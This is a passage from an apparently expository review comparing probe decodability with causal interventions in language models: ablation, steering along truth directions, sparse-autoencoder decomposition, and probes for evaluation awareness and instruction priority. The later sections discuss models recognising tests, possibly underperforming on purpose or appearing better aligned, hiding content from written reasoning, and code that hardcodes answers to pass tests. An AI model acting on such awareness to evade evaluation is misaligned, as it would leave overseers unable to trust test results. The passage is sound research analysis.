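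Canby and colleagues trained separate validation probes for the two properties, on data they had not used to build the interventions. They sampled these data so that the two properties were independent, which meant that relying on one property would not help a probe predict the other. They then applied the validation probes to the edited activations.

Completeness measures how thoroughly an intervention changes the target. Some of the interventions try to reverse the subject's number. Their completeness is the probability that the validation probe assigns to the new value. Others try to remove number altogether, in which case the probe should assign a probability p of 0.5 to each value:

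completeness of removal = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|

Intervention specificity depends on how much the probe for the other noun changes its prediction. If it assigns a probability q to "plural" before the edit and q′ afterwards, then

specificity = 1 − |q′ − q| / max(q, 1 − q)

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and the researchers average them over the test examples. They define reliability as the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. The table shows each method's results in BERT's final layer, at the strength where that method was most reliable.

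| Method | Aim | Completeness | Specificity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Reverse | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Reverse | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Reverse | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Reverse | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Remove | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Remove | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP, but it pushes activations across the probes' decision boundaries instead of projecting out the probes' directions. FGSM, AutoAttack and PGD search for a small change to the activations that makes a nonlinear probe predict the opposite grammatical number. RLACE looks for the smallest subspace whose removal stops a linear probe from predicting the concept.

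Every method became less specific as it became more complete, because settings strong enough to transform the target also altered the other noun's number. No method was reliable at every layer. The three nonlinear methods did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep did best in layers 10 to 12, while INLP and RLACE did worst at almost every layer. More reliable interventions generally had a larger effect on BERT's verb choices. AlterRep reduced BERT's accuracy from 98.6 per cent to almost zero.

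The low completeness of INLP and RLACE is hard to interpret. Canby and colleagues point out that no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number, so the validation probes were not trained on activations like the ones that removal produces. The formula also lowers the score when the probe's predictions are confident, even if they are no more accurate than chance. A completeness of 0.33 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.83 for one of the two values. If that value is wrong as often as it is right, the information is gone, but the score is still 0.33. The probe's accuracy after the edit would distinguish this case from one where the information remains.

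Specificity is also limited because it covers only the one other property the researchers chose to measure. An intervention could score well on it while damaging everything else.

### Readable neurons that a network can spare

Decoding and ablation also give conflicting results for individual neurons. Linear probes on image classifiers favour highly selective units, which respond mainly to one class. *Much Easier Said Than Done* (2022) reports that removing those units does only slight damage, and only in some cases. In four image networks, a combination of selectivity and average activity predicted the damage better than selectivity alone. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) offers redundancy as the explanation for earlier discrepancies between the effects of removing single units and removing groups.

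Code models show a similar gap. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) probed Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for the same distinction as in OpenCoder, between a Python keyword in its normal role and the same word elsewhere. For 24 concepts, accuracy was 97.6 to 99.7 per cent at all 28 of the model's layers. Wilam then removed, one layer at a time, the neurons that were consistently active only when the keyword had its normal role.

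For *import*, removing 72 selected neurons lowered the log-probability of the correct token by 0.054 more in the normal role than elsewhere, compared with 0.007 for random neurons. Wilam counts this as a clear success, along with *try*, *while* and *assert*. For *break*, removing the 362 selected neurons had a smaller effect than removing random ones (0.032 versus 0.066). Removal had no measurable effect for concepts with fewer than about 20 selected neurons, although probes could still read those concepts.

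Even the clear successes are small, since a change of 0.054 lowers a probability by about 5 per cent. Wilam also reports each effect at the layer where it was largest, which favours positive results. The null results for small sets apply to the selected neurons, not to the concepts, because Wilam's threshold excludes weakly active neurons. The probes can combine many of these weak neurons into one accurate score.

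### Null effects, drops and backup pathways

Removing a probe's direction instead of individual neurons does not solve the problem. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained small networks on tasks such as tracking whether the number of 1s seen so far in a sequence is odd. After projecting out a probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the edited activations. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

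Jiang explains this with an activation that stores the same bit twice, as (y, y). Suppose the probe reads the first copy and the researcher deletes it. Performance stays the same if the rest of the network reads the second copy, but collapses if it reads the first. Neither outcome shows whether the network needs the bit, because the second copy remains in the activation. A collapse does show that the network reads the deleted direction.

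Deleting a single direction had reduced the networks' above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9 per cent on the odd-or-even task and a related one. Jiang then used INLP to remove many directions, which reduced it by 78 to 98 per cent in nine of ten combinations of network and task. Removing random subspaces of the same size lowered it by at most 3.9 per cent. The large losses are not very surprising, since the probes' labels were the networks' own correct answers and most of the edits were to the last layer.

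In one run, a new probe performed at chance after INLP, but the network still solved the task. Jiang describes the answer as linearly undecodable there. However, this network produces its answer from the last layer with a nearly linear readout, so a successful linear probe should exist, and fitting probably failed to find it.

A null effect is therefore uninformative unless the removal worked. In the secret-bit game, deleting up to eight directions at layer 24 left the bit decodable with a score of at least 0.91, so Jayabahu called the ablation result uninterpretable rather than negative.

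Even a complete removal can have little effect if another part of the network compensates. Researchers have studied this in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, are mainly responsible for copying "Mary" to the end. When these heads are removed, backup heads take over some of the copying. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the other heads by how much damage each caused when removed alone, which identified the eight known backup heads with an AUROC of only 0.60. Ranking heads by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were removed raised the AUROC to 0.94.

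*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some apparent repair comes from reduced opposition to the main heads, rather than from a backup switching on. In the intact model, some heads counteract the main heads' output, and they do this less when the main heads are removed. The net effect of the removal then understates what the main heads contributed. The amount of compensation also depends on how much one removes. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found that as researchers removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one by one, the backup response grew and the opposing heads' suppression fell almost to zero.

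These experiments removed attention heads, so they don't establish that a network compensates in the same way for a deleted concept direction, but anyone interpreting a null result should consider that possibility. If a new probe confirms that the concept is no longer linearly decodable, a null result supports the claim that the model can do this task without that linear information at that layer. It doesn't show that the intact model ignores the concept, which might reach the output in nonlinear form, through an earlier layer or along a backup pathway.

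If removing the directions associated with a concept lowers a model's performance more than a matched random removal does, the performance depends on something in those directions. To attribute the drop to the concept, a researcher also needs evidence that the edit preserved correlated properties and that the model makes the errors that losing the concept would cause.

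## Truth directions: what the probe reads and what the model uses

Researchers can also steer along a probe's direction instead of removing it. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) steered Llama 2 models with several kinds of truth probe and found that probes with similar accuracy could differ greatly in how far they moved a model's answers.

Their simplest probe uses the vector from the centroid of false statements to the centroid of true ones, δ = μ_true − μ_false. They compared it with logistic regression.

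### The simpler probe had the larger effect

To decide where to steer, Marks and Tegmark gave the 13-billion-parameter model a prompt that ended with the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago" and substituted activations from that run into the original, one at a time. Some of the substitutions that most changed the model's TRUE or FALSE answer were at the end of the statement and at its closing punctuation, so they steered there.

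They took probe directions from one set of statements and tested them on another, about the meanings of Spanish words. For false statements they added the direction and calculated

effect = (D_edited − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

where D is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). An effect of 0 means the edit changed nothing, and 1 means the model called false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. For true statements they subtracted the direction and calculated the reverse effect.

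| Probe trained on | Logistic, 13B | Centroid line, 13B | Logistic, 70B | Centroid line, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Cities, with negated statements | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| Larger and smaller numbers | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 1.02 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

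*Effect of turning false statements true / true statements false.*

In the 13B model, the centroid line had a much larger effect than the logistic direction, although both kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70B model, the difference in effect was small for probes trained on true and false statements, and the logistic direction sometimes had the larger effect.

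The last row is a control, for which Marks and Tegmark trained probes on ordinary text ending in either a likely or an unlikely word, without truth labels. These probes classified statements worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable, yet their centroid line still moved the 13B model's answers by 0.70 and 0.54. They suggest that the shift occurs because truth and probability are strongly correlated in the Spanish statements (r = 0.95). A large steering effect is evidence that a direction influences the answer, but the direction may represent something that only correlates with truth.

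### Two accurate probes, 50 degrees apart

Marks and Tegmark attribute the difference between the two directions to a second feature that overlaps with truth. Suppose truth moves an activation one unit up or down along a direction u, and another feature, such as topic, varies independently of truth along a direction v whose cosine with u is 0.8. Changes in topic then add noise to measurements along u, and logistic regression reduces that noise by choosing a direction tilted away from v. They prove that this direction is proportional to Σ⁻¹δ for Gaussian classes with the same covariance matrix Σ.

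If topic has a standard deviation of 0.5 and every direction has additional noise of 0.1, the centroid line classifies 99.2 per cent of statements correctly and the logistic probe classifies nearly all of them correctly. The two directions are 50 degrees apart.

The tilt also shortens the edit. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that, according to its own probe, adding it turned the average false statement into the average true one. For the centroid line, the edit is δ itself, while for a logistic probe with unit direction w, it is (w·δ)w, the component of δ along w. In the example, the logistic edit moves the activation only 41 per cent as far along u as the centroid edit does.

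If the model's later layers read truth along u, the logistic edit will have a much smaller effect than the centroid edit. If they read it along w, as the logistic probe does, the two edits will have the same effect. The 13B model's results therefore suggest that it does not read truth the way its logistic probes do. But the centroid edit also changes everything else that differs on average between true and false statements, which could explain some of its larger effect.

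### Breaking a truth probe into features

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, asked which parts of a truth direction affect a model's answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of directions from a long fixed list:

x ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is how active that feature is. Most features are inactive for any given text. A probe's score splits into one contribution per feature, fᵢ(w·dᵢ).

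Tiwari and colleagues told Gemma-2-9B to answer incorrectly when asked whether statements were true. At layer 20, their probe direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features in two ways. The probe ranking orders them by |w·dᵢ|, which measures how closely each feature's direction aligns with the probe's. The gradient ranking orders them by how much a small change in each feature's activity would shift the model's output between "True" and "False".

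The two rankings shared 12 of their top 100 features, far more than the 0.61 expected by chance but still a small minority. The rank correlation across features was only 0.10.

They did not use a logistic probe because its most important features depended too much on the training penalty. Its training accuracy stayed between 98 and 100 per cent across four penalty settings. But the reported overlaps imply that, of the 30 features with the largest weights in the unpenalised probe, 23, then 18, then 4 remained in the top 30 as the penalty increased.

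The researchers then removed sets of features from the activations and counted how often the model's answer flipped. According to the paper's abstract, removing features high in both rankings flipped up to 27 per cent of answers, compared with 6 per cent for features high only in the probe ranking and 1 per cent for random features. However, the 27 per cent comes from removing 54 features, while the 6 per cent matches the result for removing 16. The differences are smaller when every set has 16 features.

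| What the researchers removed | Answers flipped | Relative change in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 features chosen for their contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| 16 features highest in the probe ranking | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| 16 features highest in the gradient ranking | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

When the researchers chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed further. The shared features flipped 12.2 per cent of answers and the probe-only features 8.5 per cent.

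Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features partly for their gradients, but gradient sensitivity does not explain the result. Features chosen for their gradients alone flipped fewer than half as many answers as the shared ones (fourth row). The researchers attribute the result to the shared features being both active and aligned with the probe. But neither ranking takes activity into account, and the gradient ranking hardly correlates with it (r = 0.07), so the advantage of the shared features remains unexplained.

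The first row complicates the paper's main contrast. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activity of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the probe's score, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activity of 5 adds 1.5. The probe ranking would still put the first feature higher. When the researchers took activity into account, the features that contributed most to the probe's score also flipped the most answers, nearly as many as the 18.1 per cent flipped by removing the whole probe direction.

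The experiment is therefore good evidence for Tiwari and colleagues' conclusion that one can't find the features a model uses from a probe's weights alone, but it is not evidence that this probe and the model rely on different information. The random control is also weak, because most features are inactive on any given text and removing them changes almost nothing. Removing equally active features would be a stricter test.

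It's also unclear how much the flips have to do with truth. In one test of 800 statements, the model answered "True" 710 times before any edit. Removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". The researchers take this imbalance as a sign that the features push the answer in a consistent direction, but about 80 of the 90 flips would have been from "True" to "False" if both answers were equally likely to flip. The model's accuracy also fell from 40.3 to 33.0 per cent, so the edit did not make it more honest.

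An autoencoder can also miss most of what a probe reads. Tiwari and colleagues applied the same method to a probe for code that passes visible tests by hardcoding the answers. The autoencoder's reconstruction preserved only 26 per cent of that probe's margin. Removing features changed about a third of the probe's predictions on the reconstructed activations but almost none on the original ones. Without this check, the researchers could have mistaken a failure of the decomposition for a finding about the model.

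### Answering as a scholar of 1500

To test whether truth directions explain a large change in a model's answers, Ghosh asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. With this persona, the models said that 41 to 89 per cent of the falsehoods believed at the time were true, compared with 3 to 6 per cent without it. The truth probes' scores for these statements also moved toward "true".

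Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the model's answers by only 0 to 13 per cent, so the probe scores alone don't show that the persona changed the answers by changing what the model represents as true. Ghosh also tested a probe at the position where the model produces its answer. Its scores correlated with the answer at 0.82 to 0.94, enough to predict at least two thirds of the variation in the answer, but the probe's direction accounted for only 1 to 18 per cent of the persona's effect. Ghosh reports similar results when the models wrote full sentences and when fine-tuning, instead of a prompt, induced the persona.

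Ghosh is fairly confident that the persona effect holds across at least four model families, but less certain about the mechanism. The results cover only linear probes. The title's claim that the answer "doesn't go through" the truth probes is reasonable for the directions Ghosh removed. But a small effect in a removal test doesn't rule out that the model used a different copy of the information, such as another of the perpendicular truth directions that Ying and colleagues found.

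During role-play, a probe's score for a false statement might rise because the persona would believe it, or because role-play raises the score of every false statement. *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tests this by pairing claims that a historical figure would have believed with claims on the same topics that the figure would have rejected, according to their post on the study. Both kinds of claim are false today, so a difference in how far their scores rise is better evidence than a rise alone that the probe is following the persona's beliefs.

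A model may also use a truth direction for something other than its next answer. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer network on data in which true statements tended to appear alongside true statements, and false ones alongside false. Recognising whether a text was mostly true or mostly false helped the network predict later tokens. The network memorised individual facts within a few training steps, and much later learned to separate true from false statements linearly, which lowered its prediction loss. Experiments with pretrained language models were consistent with this pattern.

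If large models use truth directions this way, removing one might impair their predictions of the text that follows a statement without changing whether they answer "True" or "False" when judging it. A test that measures only those answers would miss that use.

### Restricting a probe to directions that affect the output

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied why some directions steer a model better than others. They measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability of the tokens associated with it. For a small edit v, the change in that probability is approximately

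σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv)

Here Jv is the change the edit causes in each token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability), and r is 1 for the concept's tokens and 0 for all others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability.

The first factor, capacity, measures how much the edit changes the output. The second, responsiveness, depends on how likely the concept's tokens already are. The third, alignment, measures whether the edit favours those tokens over others.

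If the concept's tokens have total probability q, responsiveness equals √(q(1 − q)). This is 0.5 when q is 0.5 but only 0.03 when q is 0.001, so the same edit has about a sixteenth of the effect if the other two factors stay the same. An edit along a truth direction might therefore fail to change an answer because the model gave that answer a probability close to 1, even if later layers use that direction.

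Shafran and Geva tested four models on 50 concepts, from expressions of trust to geographic locations. Depending on the model, the output was sensitive mainly to 23 to 47 directions, about 1 per cent of the available dimensions. With all edits scaled to the same length, centroid lines had 26 per cent more capacity than linear probes. This supports Marks and Tegmark's finding, which came from edits of different lengths, although the advantage is much smaller than theirs in the 13B model.

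Shafran and Geva then built what they call causal probes. For each concept and layer, they found the 128 directions to which the output was most sensitive, averaged over texts with and without the concept. They trained a linear probe as usual, but after every training step they projected its weights back onto those directions.

Median accuracy fell from 93.8 per cent with ordinary probes to 90.4 per cent with causal probes, which means about 50 per cent more errors. Steering improved by a median of 118 per cent in Gemma, 57 per cent in Qwen, 23 per cent in Mistral and 17 per cent in Llama, on a score that combines how clearly the text expresses the concept with how fluent it is. Ordinary probes evidently put weight on directions that slightly improve their predictions but barely affect the model's output. However, the causal probes often steered only about as well as centroid lines, which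 require no gradients.

Successful steering with a causal probe's direction does not show that the model itself uses that direction to represent the concept. The method selects directions for their influence on the output, so adding one should have an effect. A researcher would still need to remove the direction, or replace its value with one from another text, to test whether the unedited model relies on it.

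The most effective direction also varied with the text. In most models, the best directions for the same concept in two different contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. A direction taken from one context achieved at most 40 per cent of the alignment of the best direction in another. Shafran and Geva did not test whether truth behaves like these 50 concepts. If it does, a fixed truth direction could steer a model well on one prompt and badly on the next, even if the probe is accurate on both.

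### What the angles between probes can show

Some researchers treat the direction a probe learns as evidence in itself. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained six probes on OLMo-2 1B, each to distinguish neutral sentences from sentences about one moral category (care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity or liberty). All six reached 100 per cent accuracy at some layer, so the study compares the angles between their directions.

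At a representative layer, the average cosine between pairs of directions was 0.26. Reblitz-Richardson reasons that values near 1 would indicate a single moral detector and values near 0 would indicate six unrelated ones. The study interprets intermediate values as "integration", meaning the model distinguishes the categories but also represents what they share.

A control supports the idea that the moral probes share something. Six probes for non-moral properties, such as tense and topic, were just as accurate and each had its own matched neutral sentences, but their average cosine was only 0.013. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the shared component could be emotional charge instead of morality, because the moral sentences are also more emotive.

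The cosine depends heavily on how one builds the probes. When six non-moral probes shared one set of neutral sentences, their average cosine rose to 0.53. This is close to what simple geometry predicts, because if seven centroids lie at equal distances from the origin in perpendicular directions, the lines from one of them to any two others have a cosine of 0.5. The moral directions also had a higher average cosine when computed as lines between centroids (0.41) than as probe weights (0.22).

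Noise also lowers the cosine, and each moral probe had 2,049 parameters but only 64 training examples. To test stability, Reblitz-Richardson resampled the training pairs with replacement, retrained the probes, and counted a direction as stable if its average cosine with the original was above 0.8. But a resampled dataset reuses many of the original pairs, so even a centroid line calculated from pure noise in many dimensions has an expected cosine of about 0.71 with the original.

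At the threshold of 0.8, the same calculation implies that centroid lines from two independent samples of the *same* concept would have a cosine of only about 0.4. Trained probes may behave somewhat differently, but a cosine far below 1 is weak evidence that two directions are distinct. Noise cannot easily explain why the moral cosines are consistently positive, so there is stronger evidence for a shared component than for six separate categories.

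The study also includes probes for moral dilemmas, such as a conflict between care and authority. On average, the directions for the two conflicting categories explained about 12 per cent of the squared length of a dilemma direction, compared with 4 per cent for unrelated categories. Reblitz-Richardson infers from the unexplained 88 per cent that the model represents the conflict itself. But with only 16 training pairs per dilemma, much of that remainder could reflect estimation noise or vocabulary specific to those scenarios.

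The angle between two probes measures how similar their directions are. If their unit directions have a cosine of 0.26, moving an activation one unit along the first raises the second probe's score by 0.26. This overlap can help explain why a probe transfers to new data, especially if the cosine takes the variance of the data into account. But without an intervention, it can't show that the model uses what the probes share. Likewise, the different directions that Azizian and colleagues found across tasks don't show that the model uses separate representations. To test the moral probes, one could steer the model along the care direction and measure whether its judgements about fairness change.

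*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) derived directions for traits such as assertiveness while a model played different personas, and found that the direction for a trait changed with the persona. These changes corresponded to differences in how the model behaved under steering and in how well the probes worked. Because the study measured both geometry and behaviour, its geometric results are informative about how the model behaves.

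## Evaluation awareness and instruction priority: readable signals with uneven causal effects

Some probes look for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it rather than using it for real work. Evaluation awareness matters because developers and governments rely on tests to predict how a model will behave after release. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), by Nguyen and colleagues, warns that a model that recognises a test might underperform on purpose or appear better aligned than it is. Apollo Research (2026) adds that if such a model can also deceive, it could look harmless during testing and behave differently afterwards.

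The UK AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor these models are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Recent models are also better at following instructions to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. A model could therefore recognise a test without writing that down, which is one reason to look for evaluation awareness in activations.

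### What survives when the prompt changes

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, studied 37 open models and asked them whether each of 500 chat transcripts came from an evaluation or from real use. The best model, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for human annotators. On Devbunova's prompts, which vary format and purpose independently, the best AUROC was 0.622, and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct fell from 0.676 to 0.508. Much of what looked like awareness was sensitivity to the format of benchmark questions.

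They then compared Gemma's answers with the predictions of a logistic probe on its activations. The 400 questions came from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half typical of testing and half of deployment. They trained the probe on the original prompts and tested it on altered versions of held-out ones.

| Version of the prompt | Gemma's accuracy | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.575 | 0.996 |
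| Adds instructions to show reasoning and answer in a fixed format | 0.510 | 0.983 |
| Adds a statement that the assistant is undergoing testing | 0.427 | 0.991 |
| Adds that statement and a warning that training would modify an AI that didn't comply | 0.338 | 0.991 |

Nayan and colleagues conclude that the changes destroy the model's answer but not its internal representation. The probe scores show that the distinction remained decodable, but each of the three versions adds the same text to every prompt. If that text shifts the activations of both classes in roughly the same way, AUROC will hardly change, so this is an easier test than paraphrasing the questions. The researchers also wrote neutral paraphrases, which significantly lowered the accuracy of 13 of 36 models, but they list no scores for this probe on those paraphrases.

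The fall in accuracy also has an ordinary explanation. A prompt that says the assistant is being tested gives the model a reason to answer "test". When the researchers added that statement, Gemma's accuracy rose by 27.5 points on testing prompts and fell by 57 points on deployment prompts.

After the changes, Gemma's answers carried more information about the class than before, but in the wrong direction. An accuracy of 0.338 on a balanced two-way question is well below chance, and reversing every answer would give 0.662, which is better than the original 0.575. The truth probes showed a similar reversal when a model deceived, ranking answers backwards.

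A probe built from the difference between class averages stayed near chance on the same task. Nayan and colleagues say this rules out the possibility that the logistic probe succeeded through leakage, by recognising individual questions. This argument is weak because logistic regression can memorise examples using low-variance directions that barely affect the class-average probe's scores. Keeping the test questions out of the training data is a better safeguard.

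Another set of probes, trained on contrasting prompts, gave much lower scores. At each model's best layer, their AUROCs on questions from the same dataset ranged from 0.60 to 0.86, while the average over all layers was usually close to 0.5. Choosing the best of 15 to 47 layers after seeing the scores inflates the best-layer scores. Nayan and colleagues also say that nearly every model encodes more awareness than its behaviour reveals, but they compare probe scores on the dataset questions with the models' answers about the chat transcripts, which is a different task.

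The same caution applies to their finding that probe scores and transcript classification were almost uncorrelated across models (−0.11). The low correlation could mean that encoding the distinction and reporting it are separate abilities, or only that the two tasks differ.

### One layer or three

Nayan and colleagues tested whether the direction affects behaviour by adding it to the activations. Adding it at a single layer changed AUROC on the transcripts by at most 0.017 in two Qwen models and one Gemma model. Adding it at layers 4, 9 and 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered AUROC by 0.123. The single-layer results alone would have suggested that the direction has almost no effect.

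The researchers attribute the difference to the number of layers. But they report no single-layer result for Llama and no three-layer result for the other models, so the difference could equally come from the choice of model.

They compared the learned direction with a random vector at the same three layers. The positive setting pushes towards "evaluation" and the negative one towards "deployment".

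| Steering | AUROC | Answers "evaluation" on evaluation transcripts | Answers "evaluation" on real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.676 | 78.7% | 67.1% |
| Learned, positive | 0.552 | 85.2% | 82.8% |
| Random, positive | 0.685 | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Learned, negative | 0.601 | 51.8% | 46.3% |
| Random, negative | 0.608 | 84.9% | 78.6% |

The paper's summary says that random controls did nothing, which is true of AUROC in the positive setting. In the negative setting, the random vector lowered AUROC almost as much as the learned one. In the positive setting, it also raised the share of "evaluation" answers nearly as much as the learned vector did. A single random vector is a poor control when random vectors can have such large effects. Testing many would show how unusual the learned vector's effects are.

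Steering also changed the results on the other two tasks. On 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, steering towards "evaluation" raised the share that succeeded by 7.5 points, while the random vector lowered it by 2.5. On the situational awareness questions, the researchers say discrimination rose from −0.05 to 0.945 and the model labelled every deployment prompt an evaluation. If discrimination means what it does for the transcripts (the share of "evaluation" answers on evaluation prompts minus the share on deployment prompts), the two statements can't both be true.

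The HarmBench result is surprising because it runs opposite to the usual concern that models behave better when they think someone is testing them. In the same study, telling 35 models that a grader would assess their response lowered their average compliance with harmful requests by 4.8 points, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it by 5.8 points. Adding the vector evidently differs from telling the model about a test, so the vector may be changing something else.

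### When the vector also points towards refusal

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, November 2026) raises the possibility that a steering vector for evaluation awareness overlaps with the direction that makes a model refuse requests. Adding the vector would then also push the activation towards refusal, and the model would refuse more often whether or not it had come to believe it was being tested.

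Feng and colleagues looked for the individual neurons involved. They collected written reasoning from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, and had another model mark the sentences that mentioned a test. For each neuron, they calculated

d = (average activation in marked sentences − average elsewhere) / pooled standard deviation

and ranked the neurons by the size of d. Only 3 of the 147 marked sentences contained explicit refusal wording, so the ranking should not simply pick out neurons that respond to such words. Even so, one of the selected neurons promoted words such as "test" and "testing", while another promoted "refuse" and "avoid".

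They then fixed the selected neurons at their average activation elsewhere in the reasoning. With 5,000 neurons fixed, the share of responses mentioning a test fell to at most 1.4 per cent, from between 12.6 and 51.8 per cent depending on the model and benchmark. Fixing random neurons from the same layers had little effect.

The evidence that the edit reduced unspoken awareness is weaker. Feng and colleagues measured this awareness with a linear probe that had an AUROC of 0.814 on held-out prompts. Just before the model began to reason, the probe's score was 1.98 units lower with 30,000 selected neurons fixed and 1.07 units lower with 30,000 random neurons fixed. More than half of the drop with the selected neurons could therefore come from disturbing so many neurons at once.

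Mentions of testing and refusals did not always change together. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, fixing 1,000 neurons greatly reduced the mentions but left the refusal rate close to its original level. Ordinary steering away from evaluation awareness lowered refusals but only weakly reduced the mentions, which is consistent with the steering vector acting on refusal directly.

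A further test used questions from another benchmark, SorryBench, on which the model never mentioned testing, with or without the edit, so removing such mentions could not explain any change in refusals. Fixing 30,000 neurons still reduced refusals from 56.5 to 46.4 per cent, compared with 54.5 per cent when random neurons were fixed.

### How much of the drop comes from refusal itself

To separate the two effects, Feng and colleagues repeated the edit without letting it change the layer's output along the refusal direction. If Δ is the change that the edit would make and r is a unit vector along the refusal direction, they applied

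Δ − (r·Δ)r

Mentions of testing stayed near zero, but about half of the lost refusals returned. The researchers divided the total decrease on SorryBench into three parts:

| Possible route from the edit to fewer refusals | Share of the decrease |
|---|---|
| The reasoning no longer mentions a test | 4–10% |
| Less unspoken awareness, or other internal changes | 39–47% |
| The neurons write less along the refusal direction | 48–57% |

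The first share is small partly because only responses that originally mentioned a test can contribute to it. If one in eight responses mentions a test and refusal falls equally across all responses, those that mention a test account for an eighth of the decrease. A share of 4 to 10 per cent therefore doesn't show that the mention has little effect in the responses that contain it. The second share is an upper limit on the contribution of unspoken awareness, since it includes any other damage from the edit.

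The third share is the best evidence that the confound is real. Changing these neurons affects refusal through a component that one can block without restoring the mentions of testing. But awareness could still play a part in refusal, since the neurons might write along the refusal direction *because* the model has recognised a test. Checking this would require changing whether the model recognises a test without directly changing the neurons, for example by changing the prompt.

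The detailed refusal analysis covers only one model. Its results also differ in sign from those of Nayan and colleagues, who made Llama comply with more harmful requests by steering it *towards* "evaluation". The relationship between awareness vectors and safety behaviour may depend on the model or on how researchers build the vector.

### Separate to read, joined when steered

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *From Isolation to Entanglement* that checking whether a probe for one concept responds to another is not enough to avoid such overlap. They generated 382,459 sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and studied two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Each linear probe detected its own concept accurately and performed at chance on the others.

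The researchers also trained sparse autoencoders, the kind of network that Tiwari and colleagues used to break down a truth probe. To measure whether each feature i was specific to one concept, they calculated

Dᵢ = 1 + Σ Rᵢⱼ log Rᵢⱼ

where Rᵢⱼ is the feature's importance for predicting concept j. The score is near 1 if the feature predicts only one concept and near 0 if it predicts all of them equally well. Most features scored high, although it generally took about ten features to read a concept as well as possible.

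But when Mueller and colleagues steered the feature most closely associated with one concept, several other concepts often changed too. The effect of steering one feature still barely depended on whether they also steered another.

A small example shows how these results fit together. Suppose feature f₁ encodes sentiment and feature f₂ encodes tense, and a probe can read each without error. The later layers compute

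sentiment in the output = f₁ + 0.5f₂

tense in the output = 0.5f₁ + f₂

Raising f₁ by 2 moves sentiment by 2 and tense by 1. The effects of f₁ and f₂ add without interaction, but changing either feature affects both concepts. The overlap comes from how the later layers use the features, so a probe on the earlier activations can't detect it.

Awareness and refusal could be related in the same way. Even if two probes are accurate and their predictions don't overlap, steering one concept might still change the other. Checking this requires measuring the other concept after the intervention, as in the completeness and specificity tests on BERT.

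### Which instruction takes priority

A model often receives conflicting instructions, such as a system prompt that requires answers only in English and a user who asks for French. Its developer usually wants some sources of instructions to take priority over others. An August 2026 study of such conflicts applied three linear methods to activations and reported balanced accuracies of 0.81, 0.97 and 0.92. It also included metadata baselines, which use descriptive facts about the examples instead of activations.

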